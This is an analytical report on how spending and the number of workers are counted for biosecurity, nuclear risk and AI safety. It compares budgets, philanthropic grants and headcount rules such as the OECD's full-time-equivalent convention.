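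One reader objected that vaccine research and stronger health systems in poorer countries do reduce catastrophic risk. The contractor agreed that the spillovers could be large, but thought such work would help less against an unusually contagious and deadly pathogen, for which prevention matters more.

There is also some evidence that the split between areas is inaccurate. The contractor compared the figure for antimicrobial resistance with an independent estimate of $200 million to $230 million. The figure was $135 million in the first version and is $114 million in the corrected one, about half the independent estimate. The 4% might be wrong by a similar factor, although its main component is Coefficient Giving's grants, which are public and easy to check.

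Philanthropy aimed at the worst risks has grown since then. Coefficient Giving said in its April 2026 call for projects, *Coefficient Giving is seeking proposals for biosecurity*, that it expected to make more than $100 million in biosecurity grants that year, over three times the 2024 estimate of its spending.

### American biodefence spending

The United States publishes detailed budgets, so its spending should be easier to establish. 80,000 Hours says that American biodefence spending grew from about $17 billion in 2019 to $27 billion in 2026. For details, it refers readers to the Council on Strategic Risks' budget breakdown. *Introducing CSR’s new Biodefense Budget Breakdown* (Regan, 2023) presents the breakdown as a way to show total federal investment in biodefence.

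However, Lewis gave a figure of around $3 billion for 2019 on the same website. Lewis started with a health security budget of $14 billion, which also covers nuclear and chemical threats and general preparedness, and counted only the lines for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, at $1.6 billion each. Some of the rest probably helps against biological threats too, as Lewis acknowledged. Both figures are defensible, but they differ by more than a factor of five for the same country and year.

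Academic counts have used yet another boundary. Sell and Watson (2013) added up American biodefence spending from 2001 onwards at nine parts of the federal government, including the defence department and the National Science Foundation. They counted programmes devoted only to biodefence and those with significant biodefence goals among others, but excluded money purely for pandemic influenza. That exclusion makes sense in a study of defence against attacks but is strange for catastrophic risk, because much of what a country buys for an influenza pandemic would also be useful in an engineered one.

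Official figures for single agencies are more precise but cover less. ASPR's *Operating Plan for FY 2026* (2026) gives $3.69 billion to the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the part of the health department that prepares for public health emergencies. ASPR's *FY 2027 President’s Budget Request* would cut this by $355 million, to $3.3 billion. About half of the 2026 money, $1.8 billion, goes to BARDA, an office that develops and buys vaccines, treatments and tests, according to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*.

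The government also publishes an estimate of how much it should spend. In July, ASPR (2026) projected that medical defences would need $66.9 billion over fiscal years 2025 to 2029, and that funding would fall $33.5 billion short if it stayed at the proposed 2026 level. That would provide about $6.7 billion a year, against an estimated need of about $13.4 billion. The agencies that made the estimate would receive the money, and they did not consider competing priorities. Still, the estimate shows that a field can spend billions of dollars a year and have only half of what its own planners think it needs.

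### Lewis's adjustment to $1 billion

Lewis thought that neither the whole biodefence budget nor the small part aimed at catastrophe was the right measure. Lewis pictured each existing programme as an arrow whose length is its funding and whose direction shows how closely its work lines up with preventing a catastrophe. A quality-adjusted total is in effect the combined distance the arrows travel towards that goal.

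Most biosecurity programmes address catastrophic risk at least partly. Disease surveillance can detect large outbreaks as well as small ones, and efforts to stop the spread of biological weapons also cover the worst weapons. Governments also have an ordinary reason to care about events that could end civilisation, which is that these would kill vast numbers of their citizens.

But Lewis argued that the existing portfolio often overlooks risks of this size, and contrasted the cost of preventing them with the billions spent on anthrax vaccines. In 2020, the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, had a smaller budget than a typical McDonald's restaurant and about three full-time staff.

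Lewis guessed $1 billion a year. According to 80,000 Hours, most of that comes from work that does not explicitly target catastrophic risks but is unusually useful for reducing them. Lewis did not give a discount for each programme, so nobody else can check the sum. The figure is also old. 80,000 Hours still cites it in its profile, although by its own numbers American biodefence spending has risen by nearly 60% since 2019.

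If Lewis was roughly right, the some $40 million of targeted philanthropy was about 4% of the useful effort. The people it paid may have been a similarly small share of the useful workforce.

### Dividing the money by the people

The table divides each total by the 160 people in the most recent headcount.

| Money counted | Dollars a year | Dollars per person |
|---|---|---|
| All biosecurity worldwide (2024 estimate) | $130 billion | $810 million |
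| American biodefence, 2026 | $27 billion | $170 million |
| Lewis's quality-adjusted total | $1 billion | $6.3 million |
| Coefficient Giving's expected grants, 2026 | over $100 million | over $625,000 |
| 4% of philanthropy (2024 estimate) | $40–48 million | $250,000–300,000 |

Dividing $130 billion by 160 specialists gives about $800 million each, but no specialist has a budget that large. The spending figure covers a broader field than the headcount, since it includes vaccine factories, hospital laboratories and a very large number of people whom the headcount leaves out. According to the source of the 160 count, few of those people qualify because public health experts have warned about pandemics for decades but have mostly treated engineered ones as a side issue, while many biodefence specialists worry about engineered weapons but not about effects that reach far beyond a battlefield.

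Spending per person is much more ordinary when the money and the headcount cover the same organizations. The American federal bodies in the Leader's Edge article together had "tens of thousands" of employees and, in 2024, more than $20 billion. That is about $1 million per employee if they had 20,000 employees, or about $400,000 if they had 50,000.

In the last row of the table, the spending and the headcount also cover roughly the same field, since the four funders behind the 4% support many of the organisations in the headcount. The range comes from taking 4% of either $1 billion or $1.2 billion. But the spending figures come mostly from grants between 2020 and 2023, while the headcount is from 2026. If the field had fewer than 100 people in those earlier years, as Snyder-Beattie estimated it did in 2025, the same money comes to more than $400,000 per person.

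Using 2026 figures for both spending and headcount gives more than $625,000 per person from Coefficient Giving alone. Some of those grants will last several years, and some will pay for laboratories and equipment. Equipment's share could soon grow much larger. Snyder-Beattie told Wiblin that philanthropists could stockpile 30 million reusable respirators for essential workers for $150 million to $300 million. That purchase would cost more than three years of the targeted philanthropy in the 2024 estimate, but a small team could manage it.

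On the 80,000 Hours scoring table, the field's neglectedness score depends much more on how broadly the field is defined than on whether people or dollars are counted. Under the narrow definition, 160 people scores 7.6 and $40 million a year scores 6.8. Lewis's $1 billion scores 4. If the table continued past $10 billion, the broad total of $130 billion would score slightly below zero, about seven points lower than the narrow dollar total.

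## How many people work on nuclear risk, and what is spent on it?

Estimates of spending on nuclear risk, like those for biosecurity, depend mostly on how much government money the analyst counts. 80,000 Hours guesses that governments spend about $10 billion a year on reducing nuclear risk, discounts this to $1 billion, and puts philanthropic spending at $30 million to $35 million. Its figures for people are much less complete. It counted about 70 staff at three nonprofits and guessed that another 30 people work on the problem in the effective altruism community.

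### How 80,000 Hours reached $10 billion, and then $1 billion

80,000 Hours lists the budgets of several bodies that work on the problem:

| Body | Approximate yearly budget |
|---|---|
| US National Nuclear Security Administration (nonproliferation, emergency response and counterterrorism only) | $2.5 billion |
| US Defense Threat Reduction Agency | $1 billion |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (safety, security and verification) | €200 million |
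| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization | $125 million |
| UN Office for Disarmament Affairs | $10 million |
| US State Department's arms control bureau | $8 million |

These add up to a little under $4 billion, some of which goes to the safety of power stations or to work on other kinds of weapon. The remaining $6 billion is presumably what other governments spend, above all Russia and China. 80,000 Hours describes their finances as opaque and guesses that they spend less than the United States, though perhaps not much less. If Russia and China each spent $3 billion, the total would be about $10 billion. More than half of the total therefore seems to be a guess, even before the markdown.

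The figure is marked down because little of this money goes to preventing war between states that already have large arsenals. 80,000 Hours considers such a war the most likely cause of a very large catastrophe. Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons gets more money because all the nuclear powers share that goal.

No calculation supports the 90% discount. 80,000 Hours writes that $1 billion "sounds reasonable to us" and is close to its guess for pandemic prevention. That guess is presumably Gregory Lewis's $1 billion, which has no published workings either. The quality-adjusted totals for pandemics and nuclear war match partly because 80,000 Hours used one guess to check the other, so the match doesn't show that the two fields are about equally neglected.

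Other discounts would be equally defensible. Someone who thinks that a nuclear-armed Iran or Saudi Arabia would make a large war much more likely might count half the money, or $5 billion, while someone who worries only about escalation between the United States, Russia and China might count 1%, or $100 million. The field would score 2.6 in the first case and 6 in the second on the 80,000 Hours scoring table, where higher scores mean more neglected.

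### The weapons budget and its 62,000 workers

The table leaves out most of the budget of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that builds and maintains warheads. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fiscal Year 2027 Defense Budget Request Briefing Book* (2026), which takes its figures from government budget documents, the agency has $24.2 billion for weapons and $2.4 billion for nonproliferation in fiscal year 2026. For 2027, the Trump administration asked Congress for $27.4 billion for weapons and about $2.4 billion for nonproliferation. The nonproliferation request is $22.6 million, or about 1%, higher than the year before, while prices rose 2.7% in 2025.

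The rows of the briefing book add up to an increase of about $3.6 billion for the NNSA as a whole, roughly 90% of it for weapons. The printed total gives an increase of $7.4 billion, which must be a mistake. When 80,000 Hours wrote its profile, the agency was spending $19.8 billion on modernising weapons and around $2.5 billion on nonproliferation and related work. Since then, the weapons budget has grown a good deal, while the nonproliferation budget has hardly changed.

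The Defense Department spends far more on nuclear weapons than the NNSA does, because it buys the missiles, submarines and bombers. Their combined request for nuclear weapons was $98 billion for 2027, up from $87 billion for 2026.

People who believe that a modern arsenal deters attack might count all of this as spending on preventing nuclear war. American spending alone would then be about 40 times the nonproliferation budget. 80,000 Hours excludes this spending because it is unclear how new weapons affect the risk. Jeffrey Lewis, a political scientist with a background in arms control, told 80,000 Hours that rivalry between the Navy, Army and Air Force shapes American military budgets far more than strategy does.

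A count that excludes weapons programs is more useful to someone deciding whether to join an arms control group, even if deterrence works. The case for joining a small field rests on diminishing returns, and building a new submarine does not use up any of an arms control group's opportunities.

Counts of people also depend on whom they include. The Stimson Center's *Securing the Future*, a workforce study paid for by the NNSA, puts the combined staff of the agency, its laboratories and its plants at about 62,000. Roughly 2,000 are federal employees and the rest work for contractors. The total includes people who design warheads, make parts, guard sites and run offices. Another 6,000 or so people in the Air Force and 1,000 in the Navy provide security for nuclear weapons.

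Only a small part of this workforce tries to reduce nuclear risk in the sense 80,000 Hours means. If the NNSA's staff were split between weapons and nonproliferation in the same proportion as its money, about 9% of the 62,000, or 5,000 to 6,000 people, would work on nonproliferation. This estimate is crude because weapons plants spend heavily on buildings and equipment. 80,000 Hours gives only one total for the whole field, around 20,000 people, but it calculated that by dividing its $1 billion spending figure by a salary, so the total is not a separate measure of staff.

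Weapons funding is also growing faster than the federal staff who oversee it. A 2020 NNSA study found that the agency would need 2,369 federal employees by 2026, but its 2026 budget request aimed for 2,003, about 15% fewer. The government fired about 350 NNSA workers in February 2025 and then rehired them, and the Stimson Center found no lasting effect on the agency. The Air Force, however, reported a lasting loss of experienced civilian nuclear experts in the 2025 workforce reductions, which created gaps in knowledge and put more work on military staff.

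Retirements could create openings for newcomers. 80,000 Hours, citing a 2019 article, reports that around 40% of NNSA employees could retire. The Stimson Center puts the figure at 18% for the wider workforce of 62,000, more than half of whom have been at their site for less than five years. The 40% figure may be out of date, or it may cover only the small federal staff and not the contractors. Either way, it is weak evidence that the field as a whole will soon run short of people.

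### The 2025 cuts at the State Department

Arms control diplomacy depends on a much smaller group of people, many of them at the State Department. In July 2025 the department laid off 1,107 civil servants and 246 foreign service officers, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Department Starts Laying Off 1,300 Staff in Major Purge* (2025). Including departures other than layoffs, nearly 3,000 people were to leave. Most of the department works on other subjects, so we can infer little from these totals about how many nuclear specialists lost their jobs.

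The names of the closed offices are the clearest evidence. The Arms Control Association's *Trump, Laureates Agree* (2025) reports that the cuts eliminated the entire Multilateral Nuclear Affairs team. In *July 11 2025 A Sad Day For American* (2025), an essay for The Steady State, a group of former national security officials, Mark Goodman wrote that the department had also closed an office that led efforts to contain nuclear threats from Iran and North Korea. Goodman had retired from the department that February after 30 years in nuclear policy. Goodman expected that if the United States kept attending the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum, nobody with the necessary experience would be left to guide its part in the talks.

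Both accounts come from people who opposed the cuts, but they are specific about which offices closed. Without staff lists, the number of nuclear posts lost is unknown. It could be a few dozen, which would be a large loss in a specialism this small.

The department reorganised its arms control work at the same time, which makes it harder to compare staff numbers before and after. The State Department's *Congressional Notification Transmittal Letter* (2025) describes a plan to merge its arms control and nonproliferation bureaus into one bureau with 13 offices. Three of these would handle arms control, verification and the protection that US nuclear weapons provide to allies. The National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center would move to the intelligence bureau. Counting staff by bureau would show that move as a loss, even if everyone at the centre kept the same job.

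Officials and outside experts disagree about how much damage the merger does. Kimball (2025), in *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices*, reported that current and former officials expected it to reduce the government's capacity because fewer senior people would have time for these subjects. Kimball, who runs the Arms Control Association, sees a long decline that includes the 1999 closure of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, an independent body set up by the Kennedy administration. DiNanno (2026), who oversees the new bureau and four others, told the Senate that the merger was "long overdue".

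The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025), a think tank, argued that having one assistant secretary instead of two would not undermine the work. It considered Russia's and China's lack of interest in arms control a bigger obstacle, and thought funding and support for staff would matter much more than whether the bureaus merged. If that is right, the layoffs probably did more harm than the merger.

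Losing these people hardly changes the dollar total. 80,000 Hours put the old arms control bureau's budget at about $8 million a year, less than 0.1% of its $10 billion estimate of government spending. If the United States closed the whole bureau and Congress approved the 1% increase for the NNSA's nonproliferation work, American spending on reducing nuclear risk would rise by almost $15 million.

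The United States also lost a source of new experts in February 2026, when New START expired, ending the last treaty limits on American and Russian nuclear arsenals. Gross points out in *The Quiet Erosion of Nuclear Expertise in an Age of Competing Crises* that checking compliance with such treaties trained generations of inspectors, analysts and diplomats. As they retire, fewer people will have verification experience, and rebuilding that expertise would take years even if a future government funded it immediately.

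### MacArthur's exit from nuclear philanthropy

Private donors give very little compared with governments, but they support most of the people who work on nuclear risk outside government. Until recently, the MacArthur Foundation was one of the two largest of these donors. Its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) puts the foundation's nuclear grants at roughly $100 million from 2015 to 2020, or about $17 million a year. In 2021 the foundation announced that it would leave the field after a final three-year programme of about $30 million, which ended in 2024.

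MacArthur estimated that it had provided around 45% of philanthropic funding for civil society groups working on nuclear issues, but other estimates are lower. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, used a database kept by a network of peace and security funders, which recorded about $47 million a year in private grants. MacArthur gave about $15 million of that, or 32%. Gross puts the foundation's share at roughly 30%.

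Both shares may be right. If MacArthur's $17 million was 45% of the total, all donors together gave about $37 million a year. MacArthur's estimate covered civil society groups, mainly in the United States, so it could easily have left out $10 million that went to universities or to groups elsewhere. Applying the 45% to the $47 million, however, would overstate the field's loss as $21 million a year, when MacArthur was giving $17 million.

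How much the total fell depends on what other donors did. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, that annual funding dropped from around $50 million to around $35 million. That is about the drop MacArthur's exit would cause if nobody replaced its money. Toma expected funding to fall by only $5 million, to $42 million a year, because Longview Philanthropy, a newer funder, planned to give around $10 million. Gross, writing in 2026, still puts the total at $40 million to $50 million and expects it to fall.

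None of these is a tally of grants made since MacArthur left. Philanthropic funding now probably totals $30 million to $45 million, which would be a fall of 10% to 40%.

The effect on jobs is even less certain. Toma predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain" with very high confidence, in a paper urging new funders to step in. The MacArthur Foundation's evaluators interviewed 68 grantees, funders and experts between December 2022 and July 2024 but did not count jobs. They found that the foundation had given $12.8 million in flexible support to ten organisations it considered essential to the field. Nearly half of the ten had secured some replacement funding, but most of them still doubted they could go on as before.

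A few grantees also told the evaluators that women and people of colour who had recently entered the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. These accounts are some evidence of a brain drain, but they don't show how many people left. The interviews also ended in the same year as the programme. An organisation with a multi-year grant can keep its staff for some time after its funder stops making new awards, so most job losses, if there were any, would have come after the interviews.

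### Who is missing from the count of 70

80,000 Hours counts 70 full-time equivalents at the Arms Control Association, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and Ploughshares Fund, which it describes as three of the largest nonprofits in the area. The count leaves out the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which was one of the largest recipients of MacArthur's grants, and the Carnegie Endowment's nuclear programme, although 80,000 Hours recommends both to job-seekers. It also leaves out university researchers and campaign groups such as the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons. The guess of 30 people in effective altruism might include a few of those left out, but it rests on an unpublished post by the research group Rethink Priorities.

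Adding every employee of the missing organisations would make the count too high. The Nuclear Threat Initiative also works on biological, chemical and cyber threats, and nuclear policy is one of ten programmes at the Carnegie Endowment. A fair count would include only the staff who work on nuclear risk, plus a fraction for each professor who also teaches or studies other things.

A Ploughshares Fund survey, reported in *Evolving the Field* (2022), gives a rough lower limit on the number of people working on nuclear risk. The fund sent questions widely through the nuclear policy community in December 2021 and received 158 responses. About a third came from advocacy groups, a third from think tanks, and an eighth each from academia and philanthropy. The fund warns that the respondents are not a representative sample, and it does not estimate how many people work in the field.

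Still, roughly 105 of the respondents worked at advocacy groups or think tanks, more than the 100 people in the two 80,000 Hours figures combined. Some may have worked on nuclear policy only part of the time. But many people don't answer surveys, and if one in three replied, the community would have had about 475 members. Nearly half of the respondents were executives or other senior leaders, so junior staff probably replied less often. This suggests that the field outside government had several hundred people at the end of 2021, most of them in the United States, where 86% of the respondents were based.

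Two thirds of respondents to the Ploughshares survey named dwindling funding as the most critical challenge. The survey took place after MacArthur had announced its exit but while it was still paying out its last grants, so the workforce has probably shrunk since. Measuring any decline would require comparing the survey with a more recent count.

### The new consortium and its first grants

The largest remaining funder is the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation separate from the Carnegie Endowment. In April 2025 it launched a consortium of funders with Longview, Founders Pledge and PAX sapiens. The consortium had $10.2 million to give away over two years and planned to raise more, according to the Arms Control Association's *Who Will Lead the Effort to Reduce the Nuclear Threat?* (2025). That is $5.1 million a year, about a third of what MacArthur used to give. The founding members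 were already paying for nuclear work, so the consortium's budget overlaps with the estimates of total philanthropy above.

Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) lists 12 projects, chosen from nearly 500 applications, that share $5.44 million. Longview's description of its Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund values the promising proposals at over $68 million, so the consortium paid for about 8% of that amount. The proposals may overstate how much work was ready to start, since applicants have every reason to ask for money and may not have a team in place. Even so, nuclear risk looks short of money rather than people, the reverse of what Coefficient Giving reports for AI safety.

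On the same day, Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026) announced awards to 20 organisations. Eight of the grants, worth about $3 million, are Carnegie's contributions to consortium projects and are already included in the consortium's $5.44 million. With that money counted only once, the two announcements total about $10.7 million.

There is little sign that the consortium has restored the posts the field lost. Its grants pay for particular projects, such as a study of whether inspectors could detect nuclear warheads in orbit, a model of the effects of nuclear war, and talks between rival nuclear states. Much of the money will pay for researchers' time, and some of those researchers might otherwise have left. But the 12 grants average about $450,000, enough for perhaps one or two experts for two years, and none is described as general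 funding for an organisation, which MacArthur's $12.8 million provided. When the consortium launched, Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025) reported that grants would probably be at least $500,000, but only three of the 12 reached that amount.

Carnegie has aimed some of its separate grants more directly at the workforce. It gave $320,000 to the Herbert Scoville Jr. Peace Fellowship, which prepares people for careers in nuclear and international security policy, and $300,000 to Dartmouth College to train new scholars. These grants should bring more people into the field, but those people will need jobs afterwards, and MacArthur's evaluators had heard that recent entrants were leaving for lack of money. Private grants also can't replace the diplomats who lost their jobs at the State Department, because a think tank can't sign an agreement for the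 United States, though it can hire a former negotiator and arrange unofficial talks with Russian or Chinese experts.

The consortium held a second call for proposals in May 2026. After the first round, it had about $4.8 million of its original $10.2 million left to award.

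## Who counts as working on a catastrophic risk?

The headcounts for the three risks use different rules for whom to include. McAleese counted staff at AI safety organisations, the Coefficient Giving count of about 160 for biological risk included only people who work on it full-time, and 80,000 Hours added up the staff of three nuclear nonprofits. Applying several rules to the same people shows how much the headcount depends on the rule.

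### Five rules applied to ten people

The easiest rule is to list the relevant organisations and count everyone who works at them. This includes people whose jobs have nothing to do with the risk and leaves out anyone whose employer isn't on the list. Lists also go out of date. A reader of *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* looked through AI Watch, a database used for 80,000 Hours' early estimate of 300 people. At least four organisations seemed to be missing, including the Centre for the Governance of AI, which McAleese now lists at 40 full-time equivalents.

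Another approach is to count everyone who spends more than a set share of their time on the risk. A high threshold excludes people who do useful work part-time, while under a low one, someone who spends a day a week on the risk counts as much as someone who works on nothing else.

Adding up the fractions of time people spend on the risk avoids this, and gives a total in full-time equivalents (FTEs). But the analyst usually has to guess those fractions.

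Analysts can also count people by how they describe themselves. In 2022 McAleese found about 45 researchers who listed "AI governance" as an interest on Google Scholar, and by 2025 there were more than 300. The field did grow in those years, but some of the 300 had probably just adopted a label that had become popular. Self-description also misses people who do the same work but call it something else.

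Finally, one can search a database of papers for certain phrases and count the authors. This can find people whom nobody thought to put on a list. It also picks up authors who mention a catastrophe in passing, and it misses people who don't publish or who use different words.

The table applies all five rules to an invented group of ten people. The time threshold is a full-time job, as in the biosecurity count, and the keyword search finds papers that mention "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk".

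| Person | Works at a listed organisation | Full-time on the risk | Fraction of time | Says they work on it | Wrote a paper with the keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine researcher at a university | No | No | 0.2 | Yes | No |
| Language-model researcher at a university | No | No | 0.3 | No | No |
| Government inspector who verifies nuclear treaties | No | Yes | 1 | No | No |
| Security engineer at an AI company | Yes | No | 0.4 | No | No |
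| Researcher at an AI safety nonprofit | Yes | Yes | 1 | Yes | No |
| Office manager at the same nonprofit | Yes | No | 0 | Yes | No |
| Philosopher of AI at a broad institute | Yes | No | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Expert on biased hiring software at the same institute | Yes | No | 0 | No | No |
| Biologist who tests AI models for dangerous knowledge | Yes | Yes | 1 | Yes | No |
| Economist at a university | No | No | 0.05 | No | Yes |
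| Total | 6 | 3 | 4.45 | 5 | 2 |

The totals range from two to six people, and no one counts under all five rules. The treaty inspector works only on nuclear risk but counts only in the two columns that measure time, because the inspector works for a government, calls the job arms control and publishes nothing. The expert on hiring software counts only because of who else works at the institute.

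Changing the time threshold affects the count as much as switching to another rule. The total is four if people must spend at least half their working time on the risk (the three full-time people and the philosopher), and seven if a tenth is enough.

### How official statistics treat part-time work

Government statisticians have the same trouble counting people who do research and development (R&D), since many of them also teach, treat patients or design products. Their international standard, the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, defines a person's FTE as the hours they actually spent on R&D in a year divided by the hours people normally work in that year. If a normal year is 1,600 hours and the language-model researcher spends 480 of them on safety, they count as 0.3 FTE. Nobody can count as more than one FTE, even if they work very long hours or have two employers.

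The OECD asks countries to publish headcounts as well as full-time equivalents (FTEs), because either figure can be misread without the other. Counting only people whose main job is research would understate the effort, while counting everyone who does any research would overstate it. The OECD treats FTEs as the main figure for comparing countries and recommends headcounts mostly for describing the workers, for example by sex or age. Eurostat's *R&D personnel* (2026) accordingly uses FTEs to report the number of researchers in the European Union, which was 2.21 million in 2024.

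Neither the headcount nor the FTE total should include people who spend less than 0.1 FTE on research, or about 20 working days a year. This rule removes the economist from the invented group, so the official answer would be a headcount of seven and 4.4 FTEs. A reader who saw both numbers would know that many of the seven work on the risk part-time. Most published figures for catastrophic risks give only one of the two.

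A headcount also needs a date. Suppose a training programme takes two groups of 50 people a year, for three months each. It has 100 participants over the year, but they add up to 25 FTEs, and on any day there are either 50 of them or none. The OECD prefers to count people on a fixed date, since a total for the whole year can easily include the same person twice. Adding a year's participants to the permanent staff of AI safety organisations would make the field look much larger than it is on any one day.

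The OECD's rules classify workers by the tasks they did during the year, not by job title, doctorate or seniority. By this standard, any time the security engineer spent keeping dangerous models from being stolen would count, although no list of safety teams would include the post.

McAleese's counts mix two of the rules. In 2022 he said he would count only full-time researchers, but then explained that he was counting FTEs. His replies to readers of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the LessWrong copy of his newer count, show that he used something close to a full-time threshold at AI companies but tried to estimate fractions at broad research institutes.

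### Four, 6 or 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence shows how hard it is to estimate those fractions from outside. Its staff in Cambridge study many subjects related to AI, including ethics and the humanities. McAleese's 2022 list at first gave it 10 non-technical researchers, with a range of 5 to 70. A reader objected that at most a few people there focused on AI safety. McAleese counted 7 senior research fellows and 14 research fellows, saw that many also worked elsewhere, and cut the estimate to 5.

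McAleese looked at the five people on the centre's most relevant page. He had already counted one of them at another Cambridge institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and the work of another didn't seem to concern safety. He settled on an estimate of 4 people, with a range of 3 to 10.

The 2025 list gives the same centre 25 FTEs. One of the centre's researchers estimated that only a quarter of its work is relevant, which would make the figure about 6. Most of those would be in two groups, one of which tests AI systems and advises policymakers on the results. McAleese replied that he had guessed what fraction of each non-technical organisation's staff focused on AI safety, and that some of his guesses might have been too high. He offered to lower the centre's figure, but the LessWrong copy of the list still shows 25.

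He had found 21 fellows three years earlier, so 25 looks more like the whole research staff than a fraction of it. The mistake also makes the centre's safety work appear to have grown sixfold, from 4 people to 25, instead of by half, from 4 to 6.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, is a similar case. In 2022 McAleese saw a core group of about five researchers and 20 to 30 others, and entered 10 in the list. A reader had heard that well under 10 of the researchers there focused on safety. The 2025 list has 20, but it doesn't show whether the think tank hired more safety researchers or McAleese counted more of the people already there.

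Errors like these are large for a single organisation but modest for the whole field. The Leverhulme Centre, the Georgetown think tank, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute all have broad interests. If only a quarter of their listed FTEs were relevant, the non-technical total would fall from 489 to 433, or about 11%. That is probably an upper limit for these four, because McAleese may already have reduced some of their counts.

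### What publications can say about people

A keyword search avoids guesswork about organisations' staff. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) carried out the first systematic keyword search for this field in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of academic work, for documents containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" in the title, the abstract or, where available, the full text. The search returned 3,437 results.

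They then grouped the documents by the sources they cited in common and discarded the groups that most of the team considered irrelevant, such as one in which "existential risk" referred to a patient's illness. This left 1,105 documents for the review. Roughly half of the original results shared too few references with the others to join a group, so the team checked those by hand and discussed the relevant ones separately.

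The literature grew from around 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. About a quarter of each year's publications concern AI, and nearly as many concern climate change. Studies of pandemics form their own group, but most of them use "existential risk" loosely to mean that pandemics are dangerous.

The review has no group for nuclear war. Researchers had been studying it for decades before anyone coined either search term, and most still use neither. Somebody who took the review as a census would conclude that hardly anyone studies nuclear war, although the Ploughshares Fund survey suggests that several hundred people outside government worked on nuclear policy in 2021. The search also missed a paper that Jehn himself co-wrote, on growing seaweed for food after a nuclear war, because it mentions neither phrase.

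AI safety is missing for a different reason. Researchers publish much of the technical work on forums. Jehn and colleagues cite an analysis by Kirchner and others, who found only a small fraction of AI safety research in conventional academic outlets. McAleese mentions a count of more than 400 Alignment Forum posts and preprints in 2022. If a quarter of the 150 documents in the review were about AI safety, that would be fewer than 40 a year. This tenfold gap matters even though the two figures cover different kinds of writing and a forum post may take only an afternoon.

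Even a complete list of papers would be hard to convert into a number of researchers. Twenty papers could come from one team of three people or from 20 separate teams of three, 60 people in all. The review found that a few authors wrote most of the papers in the group on food security after a catastrophe, but that authorship was spread more widely in most other groups.

Many authors also appear only once. McAleese found that a standard formula, Lotka's law, fitted posts on the Alignment Forum over six months in 2022:

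authors with X posts = C ÷ X^2.3

C, the number of people with a single post, was about 80, so the formula gives 16 people with two posts, 6 with three, and about 115 authors in all. If an analyst counted only people with at least two posts as AI safety researchers, the total would drop from 115 to 35, though neither total measures how many hours people worked.

Publications are more useful for showing which topics researchers in a field work on and how that changes. In 2020, the number of new documents on pandemics rose, while the number in every other group stayed level or fell. Jehn and colleagues think researchers may have switched to COVID-19. A list of organisations would probably not have shown such a shift, because most of them would have kept the same employer.

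Publications also show where a field is concentrated. Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom contribute about 60% of publications. But OpenAlex mainly records an author's university, not the institute within it, so one can't use it to check McAleese's figure for the Leverhulme Centre.

### People who work in two fields

The biologist in the invented group tests AI models to see whether they could help someone make a biological weapon. An AI safety count and a biosecurity count could both reasonably include this person as one full-time worker. Adding the counts for the three risks would then give a total of four full-time workers for a group of three.

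The OECD's limit of one FTE per person prevents double counting in a grand total. Splitting the biologist equally would give the group 2.7 FTEs on AI, 0.7 on biology and 1 on nuclear weapons, which again makes 4.4. But the half-and-half split is arbitrary, and it hides that one person works full-time on AI-enabled biological threats. Giving such people their own row would be clearer. A reader could then add them to either field, but only once to the total.

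Real lists overlap in the same way. *Map of the biosecurity landscape* (Görlitz, Grimm and colleagues, 2023) lists organisations that work on biological risk. It includes the Georgetown think tank, with a note that it does more on AI, as well as the Simon Institute, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. All four also appear on McAleese's 2025 list, where he gives them a combined 38 FTEs.

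The same 38 people make up only about 3% of the AI safety total. But if someone built a biosecurity headcount from the map and included them, they would raise the narrow biosecurity count of 160 by nearly a quarter. Double counting therefore distorts the smaller field's count more, and makes that field look less neglected than it is.

Biological and nuclear risk also share organisations. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies are all on the biosecurity map, although much of their work concerns nuclear weapons. Counting their entire staff in both fields would include nuclear analysts in the biosecurity total and biologists in the nuclear total.

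The map also separates the seven European think tanks that explicitly focus on catastrophic or existential risks from two that work on general pandemic preparedness or biological weapons, a distinction that a single headcount would lose. All seven work on other risks too, so a count of their staff may include people who don't work on biology. Görlitz and colleagues say that most of the relevant technical research takes place in universities and, to a lesser extent, in companies. A newcomer who judged the technical field by its specialised nonprofits would miss most of the possible employers.

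Double counting can happen inside one field too. McAleese originally planned to add Alignment Forum authors to the staff of AI safety organisations. A reader looked at eight people who wrote that year's top posts and found that four or five already worked for organisations on the list. McAleese then rechecked the authors by hand to remove the overlap, which is practical for a few hundred people but would take far longer for a literature with thousands of authors.

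### Support staff

Counts differ in whether they include the people who hire staff, pay bills and run the building for a research group. The OECD includes people who directly support a research project and leaves out those who provide general services. For example, it counts an accountant who manages one research team's budget, but not staff who do the same work in a company's general accounting department.

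This is a sensible way to keep university cleaners out of the research statistics, but it inflates the headcounts of small organisations relative to large ones. If ten researchers at a nonprofit have their own administrator and ten at a university rely on a central office, the nonprofit is counted as having 11 R&D workers and the university group as having 10, even though both need the same amount of help. AI safety has many small nonprofits, so its headcount will tend to include more support staff than that of a field based in universities or national laboratories.

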